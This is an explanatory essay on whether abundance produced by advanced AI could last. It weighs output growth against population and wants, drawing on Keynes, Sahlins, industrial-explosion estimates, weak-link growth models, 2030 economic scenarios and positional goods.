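# Would abundance created by advanced AI last?

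## What does abundance mean, and what would it take for it to last?

Abundance means that output is large compared with what everyone together needs and wants. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether any society has reached it or could, and advanced AI has made the question practical. Machines that could do nearly all the work people now do, including building more machines, might raise output per person many times over. In September 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI and robots, said at the White House that the most likely outcome was an age of abundance with a "universal high income" (Stanciuc 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

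Even if that forecast comes true, the abundance might not last, because more people could come to share the output, each person could come to want more, or a few owners could keep most of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes recognized part of this problem in 1930, when he predicted that humanity might solve "the economic problem", his name for the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years. He attached a condition, which Xenos (2021) quotes in *The Original Affluent Society and the Culture of Scarcity*: "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". By 1965 the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought the hundred-year estimate had been cautious, and he told radio listeners that the most advanced capitalist countries already produced more commodities than they knew what to do with. Those countries have grown much richer since, but most of their people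 still work and budget.

### Cheap goods, high incomes and enough for everyone

People who discuss AI and abundance often fail to distinguish between a low price for some good, a high average income, and everyone having enough. Any one of these can occur without the others.

Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, predicted that "the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically", a line that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes as a promise of post-scarcity. But each price covers only one market, so a household that pays almost nothing for software and food may still be unable to afford a home where land is expensive. A low cost of production doesn't guarantee a low price either. A film costs almost nothing to copy, but viewers still pay for it because someone owns the rights. And even when a price is near zero, buyers may use so much more of the good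 that it ties up as many resources as before. For this reason, Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, tests for abundance by total spending on a good rather than by its unit price.

Musk's forecasts are mostly about total output. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 interview with *The Economist* in which Musk predicted that by 2036 AI and robots would make more goods and services than people could consume, and that money would then stop mattering. Output that large would make average income very high, but average income doesn't show how income is divided. For example, a society of ten people might produce 100 units a year when each person needs 2 units to survive and wants no more than 5. That is twice as much as they want in total, but if one person owns the machines and keeps 91 units, the other nine get 1 unit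 each and starve.

The investor Vinod Khosla made a similar point in reply to Musk, writing that money would cease to matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects several proposals from heads of AI companies that also start from the worry that high average output will not by itself give everyone enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, which taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for. Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments would be enough and would rather give citizens an ownership stake, for instance through a public wealth fund.

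Post-scarcity is the strong form of abundance, in which most goods are available to everyone at little or no cost. It differs from the end of work and from the end of any need for human effort. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* distinguishes the three, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review. In a post-work society, machines do virtually all paid labor. In what Bostrom calls a "post-instrumental" society, AI could do almost anything better than a person could, even exercise and study, so people have to ask what their own efforts are for. A post-scarcity society could still have plenty of work that people prefer to do themselves.

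### Means and wants

In *Of Justice*, written in the eighteenth century, David Hume imagines a world without scarcity to find out what property is for. Nature supplies everything the greediest appetite could want, with no labor and no uncertainty. The weather makes clothes useless, wild plants are delicious, and people spend their time on music, poetry and conversation. Hume argues that nobody would have thought of property amid such "profuse abundance", because there is no reason to call an object mine if I can pick up another just as good when someone takes it.

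Hume thought that this already held for particular goods. Nobody claimed ownership of air, and in most places nobody claimed water. People treated land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants, and Hume adds that a country with plenty of land and little water might have property in water but not in land. So a society can have abundance in one good and scarcity in another, and a rough test for the strong kind of abundance is whether anyone bothers to own the good. Hume does not say so, but free land would stop being free if enough people arrived. He concluded that most goods lie between the extremes, because nature gives little freely but work and skill can extract a great deal, and that people therefore need rules about who owns what.

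Hume's imaginary people have voracious appetites and limitless means. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins started instead from people with modest wants. His essay *The Original Affluent Society*, first published in French in 1968, defines an affluent society as one in which people easily satisfy all their material wants, which they can do "either by producing much or desiring little". On this view, scarcity is a relation between means and ends rather than a fact about tools or soil, so people with bows and arrows can have plenty if those are enough to get what they want.

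Sahlins's evidence came from studies of living hunter-gatherers. In 1948 an expedition to Arnhem Land in northern Australia recorded how two small groups spent their days, one for two weeks and the other for one. Adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, often stopped once they had enough, and ate about 2,100 calories a day. In 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee followed a camp of 41 !Kung people in Botswana for four weeks in the dry season. Each working adult spent about two and a half days a week, or some fifteen hours, getting food, not counting cooking and making tools. The camp took in 2,140 calories per person a day, more than the 1,975 Lee thought they required, and millions of edible nuts rotted on the ground each year because nobody picked them. From this and older reports, Sahlins estimated that hunter-gatherers usually worked three to five hours a day to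 produce food.

These data are thin support for a claim about all of early human life, as Sahlins partly admitted. The Arnhem Land study was short, and its subjects had metal tools and fewer neighbors competing for food than their ancestors had. *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”*, a critique of the essay, raises a harder objection by questioning whether wants are the same as needs, and whether Sahlins had any direct evidence of what these people wanted. He mostly infers their wants from their behavior, since they stopped gathering, owned little and treated what they owned carelessly. But he also explains that possessions were a burden to people who had to carry everything from camp to camp. Someone who declines a second pot because it is heavy may want one very much once they no longer have to carry it. The essay hints at this in a passage from the ethnographer Lorna Marshall,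 who expected the !Kung to want more things as they met more Europeans.

Sahlins's essay is still the clearest demonstration that everyone can have enough at a very low average income. But hunters' plenty depended on having few goods per person and a small population. The methods he lists for limiting population include long sexual abstinence while a mother was nursing, infanticide and the killing of the old. He calls the resulting small, scattered groups "the cost of living well".

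### The abundance condition

Output, numbers and wants fit into one ratio:

a = Y / (N × w)

Here Y is output per year, N is the number of claimants who must share it, and w is the amount that would satisfy the average claimant. Claimants are people, and perhaps one day also minds that run on computers. Output exceeds what everyone together wants when a is above 1 and falls short when a is below 1. In the society of ten people above, a is 100 / (10 × 5), or 2. Hume's golden age has an enormous Y, and Sahlins's hunters have a small N and a small w.

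The growth rate of a ratio is, very nearly, the growth rate of the top minus the growth rate of the bottom, and the growth rates of multiplied quantities add. This gives

growth of a = growth of Y − growth of N − growth of w

and so the abundance condition: abundance grows only while output grows faster than the number of claimants and the wants of each, taken together. Fast growth alone does not meet it. Let output grow 10 percent a year, several times faster than any rich country manages now, while the number of claimants grows 1 percent and the wants of each grow 9.5 percent. The two drains add up to 10.5 percent, so abundance shrinks by about half a percent a year. After a century of this, output is nearly 14,000 times what it was and income per head about 5,000 times, and abundance has fallen by some 40 percent. A society that started with twice what everyone wanted would be down to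 just enough in a little under 130 years. Had wants grown by 8 percent instead, abundance would have risen throughout. The break-even rate is about 8.9 percent, and no one inside such a boom would find it easy to tell which side of the line they were on.

The formula leaves out distribution, since it contains only totals and averages, so a can be above 1 while nine people in ten starve. It also depends heavily on w, the quantity that is hardest to measure. Economics textbooks commonly begin from the premise that human wants are virtually unlimited. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) repeats this premise, and accordingly expects AI to ease scarcity in information, design and analysis without ending it, because land, energy and human time stay limited. If wants are literally unlimited, a is zero at any level of output, and abundance is impossible by definition. A milder assumption also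 rules out abundance. If each person always wants twice the average income, w rises in step with Y / N, and a stays at one half forever.

Needs are easier to define than wants, and a different measure, the surplus, is useful for them. The subsistence level is the income at which a population only just maintains itself, and the surplus is output beyond what is needed to keep the existing population at that level. In the society of ten, subsistence takes 20 of the 100 units, so the surplus is 80. If everyone's wants rise from 5 units to 12.5, a falls from 2 to 0.8. The society no longer has abundance and people may be dissatisfied, but the surplus is still 80 and nobody need go hungry. If the population instead grows to fifty and output stays the same, subsistence takes all 100 units and leaves no surplus, so hunger can return.

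### What it means for abundance to be stable

A state is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. This takes more than lasting a long time, because a society might satisfy the abundance condition for generations and still contain something small that will eventually end its abundance.

Suppose that output grows 1 percent a year, wants stay fixed, and 99 percent of the population stays constant in size while the other 1 percent grows by 3 percent a year. At first the population grows by only 0.03 percent a year, so abundance rises. But the fast-growing group's share also rises, and after about 130 years it makes up a third of the population, which raises total population growth to 1 percent, the same rate as output. Abundance peaks at about two and a half times its starting level, then falls. About 230 years after the start, it is back to its starting level and still falling. Statistics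 from the first few decades would have shown very little sign of this decline.

Whether this society's abundance is stable depends on what happens as the group grows. Abundance would recover if the group's children took up the majority's habits and had smaller families, or if the society enforced a limit. Hunger would also eventually stop the growth, but only at subsistence, which is a stable state but a bad one. Economists call an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, if its population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence.

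New wants can also disturb abundance. The hunters Sahlins describes had customs that limited their numbers, so a run of births need not have ruined them. If Marshall's expectation about the !Kung was right, they had no comparable defense against wanting the belongings they saw other people had.

There are roughly three views on whether AI could bring lasting abundance. Some expect it to last because output will outgrow both population and wants. Keynes made a similar prediction, on the condition that population stayed in check. Others expect abundance to be brief, ending when population catches up and income returns to subsistence, and the economist Robin Hanson holds that we are already living in such a period. A third group thinks abundance can last, but only with limits on reproduction, copying or ownership that some authority can enforce on everyone.

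## How could advanced AI make goods abundant, and what would hold it back?

Abundance can last only if output grows faster than both the number of claimants and their wants. Growth has been slow so far, with income per person in the United States doubling about every 35 years over the past century. Most forecasts of abundance from AI assume that growth is slow because a country can build as many machines as it can afford but cannot expand the workforce that runs them in the same way. AI that did people's work would remove that limit, probably in stages.

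### From screen work to factories that build factories

AI would make cognitive work abundant first, because this work needs little new machinery beyond computers. Writing software, designing parts, drafting contracts and planning deliveries can all be done on a computer, and a firm can double the amount of this work its AI does by running twice as many copies. Services that consist mostly of such work would get cheap early. Houses would not, because even free architectural work would lower their price only a little.

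Research is largely cognitive work too, and more of it would bring better materials, machines and AI. Economists usually treat new ideas as the long-run source of growth, but they find that new ideas become harder to come by as the stock of ideas grows. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 27 percent, with the full gain taking decades to arrive. AI scientists might therefore not be enough by themselves to make goods abundant. In a paper on growth theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if people still did the research, while automating research alone might not.

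Much therefore depends on physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that robots would follow quickly once AI could do every remote job at a competitive cost. Machines can already do skilled physical work when a person controls them. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through similar devices. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but they could not see or think. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour, and so earns back its price in six weeks. Nobody has built such a robot yet, and the ones he describes as working today fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But even a robot ten times as expensive would pay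 for itself in a little over a year.

### How fast capital could grow if it reproduced itself

Robots that can do any physical job can also make robots, and the steel, chips, factories and power plants that robots need. Capital would then reproduce itself, and a short equation gives its growth rate:

growth = s × A − d

The economy grows at a rate of sA − d, where s is the share of output that goes into building machines instead of to people, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year if it does nothing else, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose a machine can build 0.8 of a machine a year and a tenth of all machines wear out. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at a continuous rate of 70 percent a year and doubles in about a year. If it reinvests half, growth falls to 30 percent and doubling takes 2.3 years. If it reinvests a quarter,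 growth is 10 percent and doubling takes about seven years. If it reinvests an eighth, the new machines only replace the worn-out ones and growth stops.

Ordinary machines follow the same equation, except that A falls as more machines are added to a fixed workforce. A workshop with ten people and ten lathes gains little from ten more lathes. Eventually most investment goes to replacing what wears out, which is roughly where rich countries are now. If machines also supply the labor, A doesn't fall. As long as land, ore and energy last, the thousandth set of robots and factories builds as much as the first, and growth continues even without new inventions.

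Estimating A is hard because no single machine copies itself. A lathe needs steel, steel needs ore and electricity, and a power plant needs concrete and turbines. In a series of essays that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. He adds each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for buildings. He then replaces every worker with robots and computing power at estimated prices, and solves for the mix of industries that could expand fastest if it reinvested everything. That mix is heavy on machinery, metals and construction. Apart from the AI and robots, he assumes 2017 production methods.

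Binder's model economy doubles every 1.2 years with factories running at an emergency pace, after allowing for construction delays and poorer ores. If every plant ran every hour of the week, it would double in nine months. If people consume a plausible share of output, these times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Tables for other industrial countries give similar growth rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he lets production methods change, for example by using cheaper, shorter-lived buildings, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

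Researchers call this process an industrial explosion. Binder finds his doubling time of about a year in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one published in 2025 by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), describes the result as a doubling roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. All these figures depend on AI and robots that can do every job in industry. A reader who reposted the interview commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little idea of how likely it is, which seems fair.

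### The slow start

Even after full automation, the economy's first doubling would take longer than later ones, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that a fast-growing economy would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the changeover industry by industry and treats energy production as the best single measure of progress, because everything else needs energy. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. The model assumes a planner directs every investment toward growth, so a real market might well be slower.

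Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. He estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. By his figures, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months once growth is under way. (He counts reinvestment after subtracting wear, so consumption slows growth less than in the example above.) At that pace, output grows tenfold in about five and a half years. Including the slow start, he estimates that the whole process would take about a decade.

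That estimate of a decade assumes that people receive half of the output, but they might receive much less. Suppose two countries start at equal size and could each grow by 80 percent a year if they reinvested all their output. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. Binder thinks such rivalry would push companies and states to reinvest most of what their machines make. Output could then grow enormously while ordinary people saw little of it, at least while the rivalry lasted.

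### Weak links

Many economists expect far slower growth, mainly because they doubt that machines will soon take over every task and think the tasks left to people would hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) calls such tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger. It was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

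How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one input is enough to raise output without limit. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5 for the tasks that make up the economy, and at that value the formula is simple:

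1 / output = f / x + (1 − f) / z

Output is measured relative to today, and f is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI can do. The economy does x times as much of those tasks as it does now, and z times as much of all other tasks.

Suppose AI makes half of all tasks free, so that x grows without limit, while everything else stays fixed at z = 1. The first term vanishes, 1 / output equals 0.5, and output doubles but rises no further. If AI makes 90 percent of tasks free, output rises tenfold, and at 99 percent it rises a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. The gain is smaller if tasks become cheap but not free. If x is 10, automating half of all tasks raises output only 1.8-fold, and automating 90 percent raises it 5.3-fold. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so by the same formula an infinite supply of today's kinds of software would make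 the country about 2 percent richer.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Holding all other inputs fixed is too pessimistic, though, when the remaining tasks need only people, because workers whom AI replaces can move to those tasks. If AI makes half of all tasks free and everyone who did them moves to the other half, the labor on each remaining task doubles and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Binder uses a similar argument against the weak-link view. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then machines could probably do the last task too.

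Extra workers don't help with every weak link. Nobody can add land to a crowded city, where homes, factories and data centers compete for the same sites. Energy supply can grow, but slowly, because power plants need so much capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* uses a model that includes the electricity used by robots and data centers, and identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

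Other delays come from rules and from the pace of human life. Permits have to wait for hearings and appeals. Even if an AI designs a drug quickly, a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Binder accepts that regulation would slow progress but doubts that it could stop it, since if one state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it is not warranted.

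Human time may be the hardest limit to remove. Parents may go on wanting a person to look after their children, and someone may have to check what the machines do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this checking as the last bottleneck, because even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent done by human overseers would limit the pace. Such a limit would rule out endless acceleration, but by the formula above, an economy in which 1 percent of tasks stays fixed can still produce a hundred times as much as today.

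The harder disagreement is over how soon AI will take on the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. On this account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster, and the benefit builds up gradually. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

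Those figures come from one of several sets of assumptions. In the paper's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere," named after the steady improvement of computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30 percent by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth runs away despite weak links, provided that automation advances fast enough.

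### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026) for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses assumptions like these to calculate figures for the US economy up to 2030. Its model divides the economy into tasks that either labor or capital can perform. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. People who lose those jobs must look for other work, often in an unfamiliar occupation, and unemployment rises while they search.

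Each scenario sets the share of tasks that AI can affect and the share of the time that firms use it for those tasks. Multiplying the two gives the share of work done with AI. The scenario also sets how much AI raises productivity on that work, how often it replaces the worker outright, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. Without AI, the model economy grows 2 percent a year.

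| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | none | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

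The modest scenario adds ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in any year of the dot-com boom, when growth peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work, in nine cases out of ten without a worker. It creates no new tasks for people, and the owners of capital collect nearly all of the extra income.

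Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP growing 5.3 percent a year by 2030. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on a task that suits it.

Several features of the model hold growth down. It leaves out any rapid advance in robotics, which is the main reason the scenarios end in 2030. Capital expands along a preset schedule and cannot reproduce itself, so no setting could produce an industrial explosion. Research adds very little, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model also omits financial crises, political conflict and catastrophes, any of which could make the real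 outcome worse. The extreme scenario's gain in GDP depends heavily on how readily investors supply new capital, and runs from 21 to 43 percent across the range of assumptions that Korinek and colleagues tried.

Even in the extreme scenario, the economy would be far from abundance in 2030. It would be about 50 percent larger than in 2024, roughly what 20 years of ordinary growth would produce. If growth then stayed at 15.4 percent, output would take another 15 years to rise tenfold.

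US statistics don't yet show which scenario the country is in. Korinek and colleagues have so far seen only muted effects of AI on the labor market, even though its use has grown rapidly. This is consistent with effects that stay small and with the start of much larger ones, because the three scenarios barely differ until after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities and adoption were rising, though the article, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), adds that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

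### Forecasts of an age of abundance

Public forecasts tend to leave out the slow start and the weak links. At the White House in September 2026, Musk predicted abundance and a universal high income. He also said that AI would give everyone better healthcare than he gets (Stanciuc) and that jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala 2026, *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*). He expected demand for human labor to grow as well (Hilotin 2026, *Elon Musk*).

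These predictions are hard to combine with the one Musk made in July, that by 2036 AI and robots would produce more than people could consume. If people's work is still essential, it is a weak link that limits output. If robots can do everything, output can grow as Binder calculates, but employers would need some other reason to want people. Both could be true for a while, as people crowd into the tasks that machines haven't yet learned. The date is also a problem. Binder allows about a decade between full automation and a wealthy American's living standard for everyone, so full automation would have to arrive almost at once for Musk to be right about 2036. In August 2026, Binder judged that AI systems were nowhere near full automation.

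Altman's forecast that prices will "eventually" fall is looser, and fits almost any of the growth estimates above. Anthropic writes that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, it could bring growth on a scale the modern world hasn't seen, but regards sharing the gains as the harder problem.

Some economists expect AI to create almost no abundance. In the best-known low estimate, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He put the likely gain below 0.53 percent, because AI has trouble learning tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Binder objects that estimates like this assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. The objection is strong, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

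Jones takes very capable AI seriously and expects large gains from it eventually, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because raising output requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker has to break only one. For instance, an attacker could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system.

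## Do people's wants grow as fast as their means?

However fast machines raise output, abundance will not grow if people's wants grow just as fast. One long test of whether they do is Keynes's forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that people would become much richer over the next hundred years and work far less. He was right about the wealth, but most people kept working much more than he expected.

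### Keynes's forecast

Keynes wrote during the Depression and wanted his readers to look past it. He estimated that the best periods of the four thousand years before 1700 were at most twice as prosperous as the worst, and that the average standard of living in Europe and the United States had since risen about fourfold. He credited technical invention and the compound growth of capital, and he predicted that "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as rich within a century. That takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

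Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which people feel only if satisfying the need lifts them above their neighbors. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs might soon be met, in the sense that people would prefer to put their further energies into something other than earning. This is a looser standard than satiation, which usually means the point beyond which more of a good adds little or nothing to a person's wellbeing. A family might enjoy a bigger house and still prefer free afternoons to earning the money for one.

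Keynes expected people to still want some work out of habit, and suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He worried more about boredom, because most of the idle rich of his day seemed to him to have found nothing worth doing.

### Richer, and still at work

By 2012, average income in the rich countries was four or five times its 1930 level, but the working week had shrunk by only about a fifth, from some 50 hours to 40. An hour's work brought in roughly five and a half times as much as in 1930, so a worker content with the 1930 standard of living could have kept it by working about nine hours a week, but hardly anyone did so.

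Across countries, too, hours worked per adult have little to do with income per head, according to *Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025), which combined labor surveys from 160 countries. Worldwide, people with jobs work an average of 43 hours a week, according to the IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026). The average over all adults is about 25.

People have taken more leisure than the working week suggests, though, mostly at the beginning and end of adult life. Crafts (2022) estimates in *The 15-Hour Week* that the hours of leisure and home production a person in the UK could expect over a lifetime rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011, more than Keynes would have expected. This was mainly because people lived longer and spent much longer in retirement. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, Crafts's figures mean that paid work took 37 percent of waking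 time in 1931 and 20 percent in 2011, counting from age 20. If people are awake sixteen hours a day, average paid work over adult life fell from about 42 hours a week to about 23, much closer to Keynes's fifteen.

*Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, argues that the working week didn't shrink further partly because of inequality. The well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling, so most people were not four or five times richer than in 1930. But inequality can't be the whole explanation, because well-paid professionals could afford to cut their hours and often work the longest. The commentary also blames advertising and a culture that offers shopping as the reward for overwork. If that is right, the economy creates some of the wants it satisfies.

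Working hours also depend on rules and institutions. Gethin and Saez find that people of prime working age work less where labor taxes are high, but the link disappears once they account for working-time regulations and the size of the formal sector. The World Inequality Database (2025) attributes much of the fall in global working time since 1800, from about 3,200 hours a year to 2,100, to trade unions and workers' parties. Employees who want a fifteen-hour week can rarely find one at the same hourly wage. Crafts adds that workers have to save for long retirements. The forty-hour week is therefore weak evidence that people's wants have no limit.

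People also spent part of the extra income on things that Keynes's readers could not have bought at any price, such as antibiotics, which meet what he would surely have called an absolute need.

Robin Hanson thinks Keynes misjudged relative needs. In the 2012 blog post *Keynes' Forager Future*, he writes that Keynes noticed the desire for status but seemed to assume people would agree to suppress it. In Hanson's view, Keynes hardly considered that individuals might keep working full time to rise above one another, or that nations might compete for rank and praise hard work for that reason.

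### Goods that cannot be made for everyone

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth can't satisfy everyone's relative needs. He called goods positional if their value depends on having more or better than others, as with rank or the best location. Even if growth gives every family a car, only a few can live on the quietest street. He thought that as material goods become plentiful, people spend a larger share of their money on positional goods. They are disappointed because everyone else is doing the same, just as no one in a crowd sees better when everyone stands on tiptoe.

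Suppose a town of a hundred families has ten houses with a sea view, and the richest ten families live in them. If every family's income rises tenfold, the price of those houses rises about tenfold too, and the same ten families keep them. The other ninety are much richer but still can't afford a sea view.

Competition of this kind doesn't always use up resources. When families bid against each other for a house, the money goes to the owner as scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot grow. The town can still feed and clothe everybody. Hirsch's example of education is more wasteful. If employers always hire the most qualified applicants, each student gains by staying in school longer than the others. When they all stay longer, the same people get the same jobs, but everyone has spent extra years studying. Both kinds of competition leave some wants unmet forever,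 but only the second takes resources away from other wants.

### Plenty from machines, scarcity from people

People may also want things from other people for reasons unrelated to rank. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell points out that some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that people value them partly because a human provides them. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but some listeners would still pay to hear a person. Trammell uses such goods to question whether the labor share, the part of total income paid as wages (about 60 percent today), would fall toward zero once machines can do all work, as it does in most economic models.

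His illustration needs only a mild taste for human performance. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods each person consumes, L the quantity of human services, and u the person's wellbeing:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, so e^−K shrinks quickly as K grows. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of wellbeing, and human services at most 1. A person can live well without any human services, and the first unit of them adds only a tenth as much wellbeing as the first unit of machine-made goods.

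To find out how people spend their money, Trammell uses the standard rule that prices settle in proportion to what one more unit is worth to buyers. One more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^−K, and one more unit of human services is worth e^−L. Spending is price times quantity, so the share that goes to human services is

L e^−L / (L e^−L + 10K e^−K)

The number of machines can grow without limit, but workers can't outnumber people, so labor per person (L) can stay fixed at 1 while capital (K) grows.

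| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services | Price of a machine-made unit, in units of human service | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10 | 6.95 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.18 | 10.56 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.001 | 10.63 |

The last row describes people who are sated with machine-made goods. Doubling their supply of these goods from 5 to 10 raised their wellbeing by less than 1 percent. They spend almost all their money on singers, coaches and cooks, yet those services supply only about 6 percent of their wellbeing. People can therefore spend a large share of their money on something they don't badly need, because everything else has become nearly free.

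Human services are also a luxury in this model, so people spend a larger share of their budgets on them as their incomes rise. In Trammell's example, people consume an average of 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human services. Someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services, while someone with a vast budget spends about five-sixths of it on them. Standard growth models can't show this because they treat all goods as one kind of output and assume people divide their budgets the same way however rich they become.

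If the world turned out like this, abundance and paid work could coexist. People would have all the machine-made goods they could use and would earn their living by entertaining and looking after one another. Human services would stay scarce, but everyone could have some, since each hour one person provides is an hour another receives. This would require incomes to be equal enough for most people to buy services as well as sell them.

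### Wants that keep growing

Trammell thinks this outcome is possible but unlikely, and expects the labor share to eventually approach zero. His reasons also matter for abundance, because several describe wants that might absorb any amount of output.

Some goods are useful only for gaining an advantage over other people. Trammell's examples include weapons, computer hacking, lawsuits, marketing and beauty products. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each replace 1,000 hours of lawyers' time with 100,000 hours of AI work. The economy now produces a hundred times as much legal work for the case, but neither side is more likely to win.

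How much of the economy such contests take up depends on how they are decided. If each side's share of the total effort decides the outcome, doubling everyone's effort halves the value of each unit, and spending on the contest stays a constant share of the economy. If the evidence settles most lawsuits once both sides have competent lawyers, further legal work is nearly worthless and its share shrinks. In war, the larger force may almost always win. An extra unit of military power would then stay as valuable as ever, and military spending could take a growing share of output without limit. Arms races are the most serious of these threats to abundance, because a country that decides it has enough weapons may lose everything else.

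Other wants have no limit even without competition. People may always want to live longer, or to alter their brains to feel more wellbeing in each moment. A philanthropist may never run out of people to help or, if it becomes possible, happy artificial minds to create. Suppose she values each unit of output she gives away at a constant half unit of wellbeing. In Trammell's function, she spends on herself only until the next unit would add less than half a unit of wellbeing, which happens at K = 3. She gives away everything beyond that and would still like more to give. People like this are comfortable, so their unmet wants are hardly a hardship. They would also save more than people who have had enough, and over time might own most of the economy.

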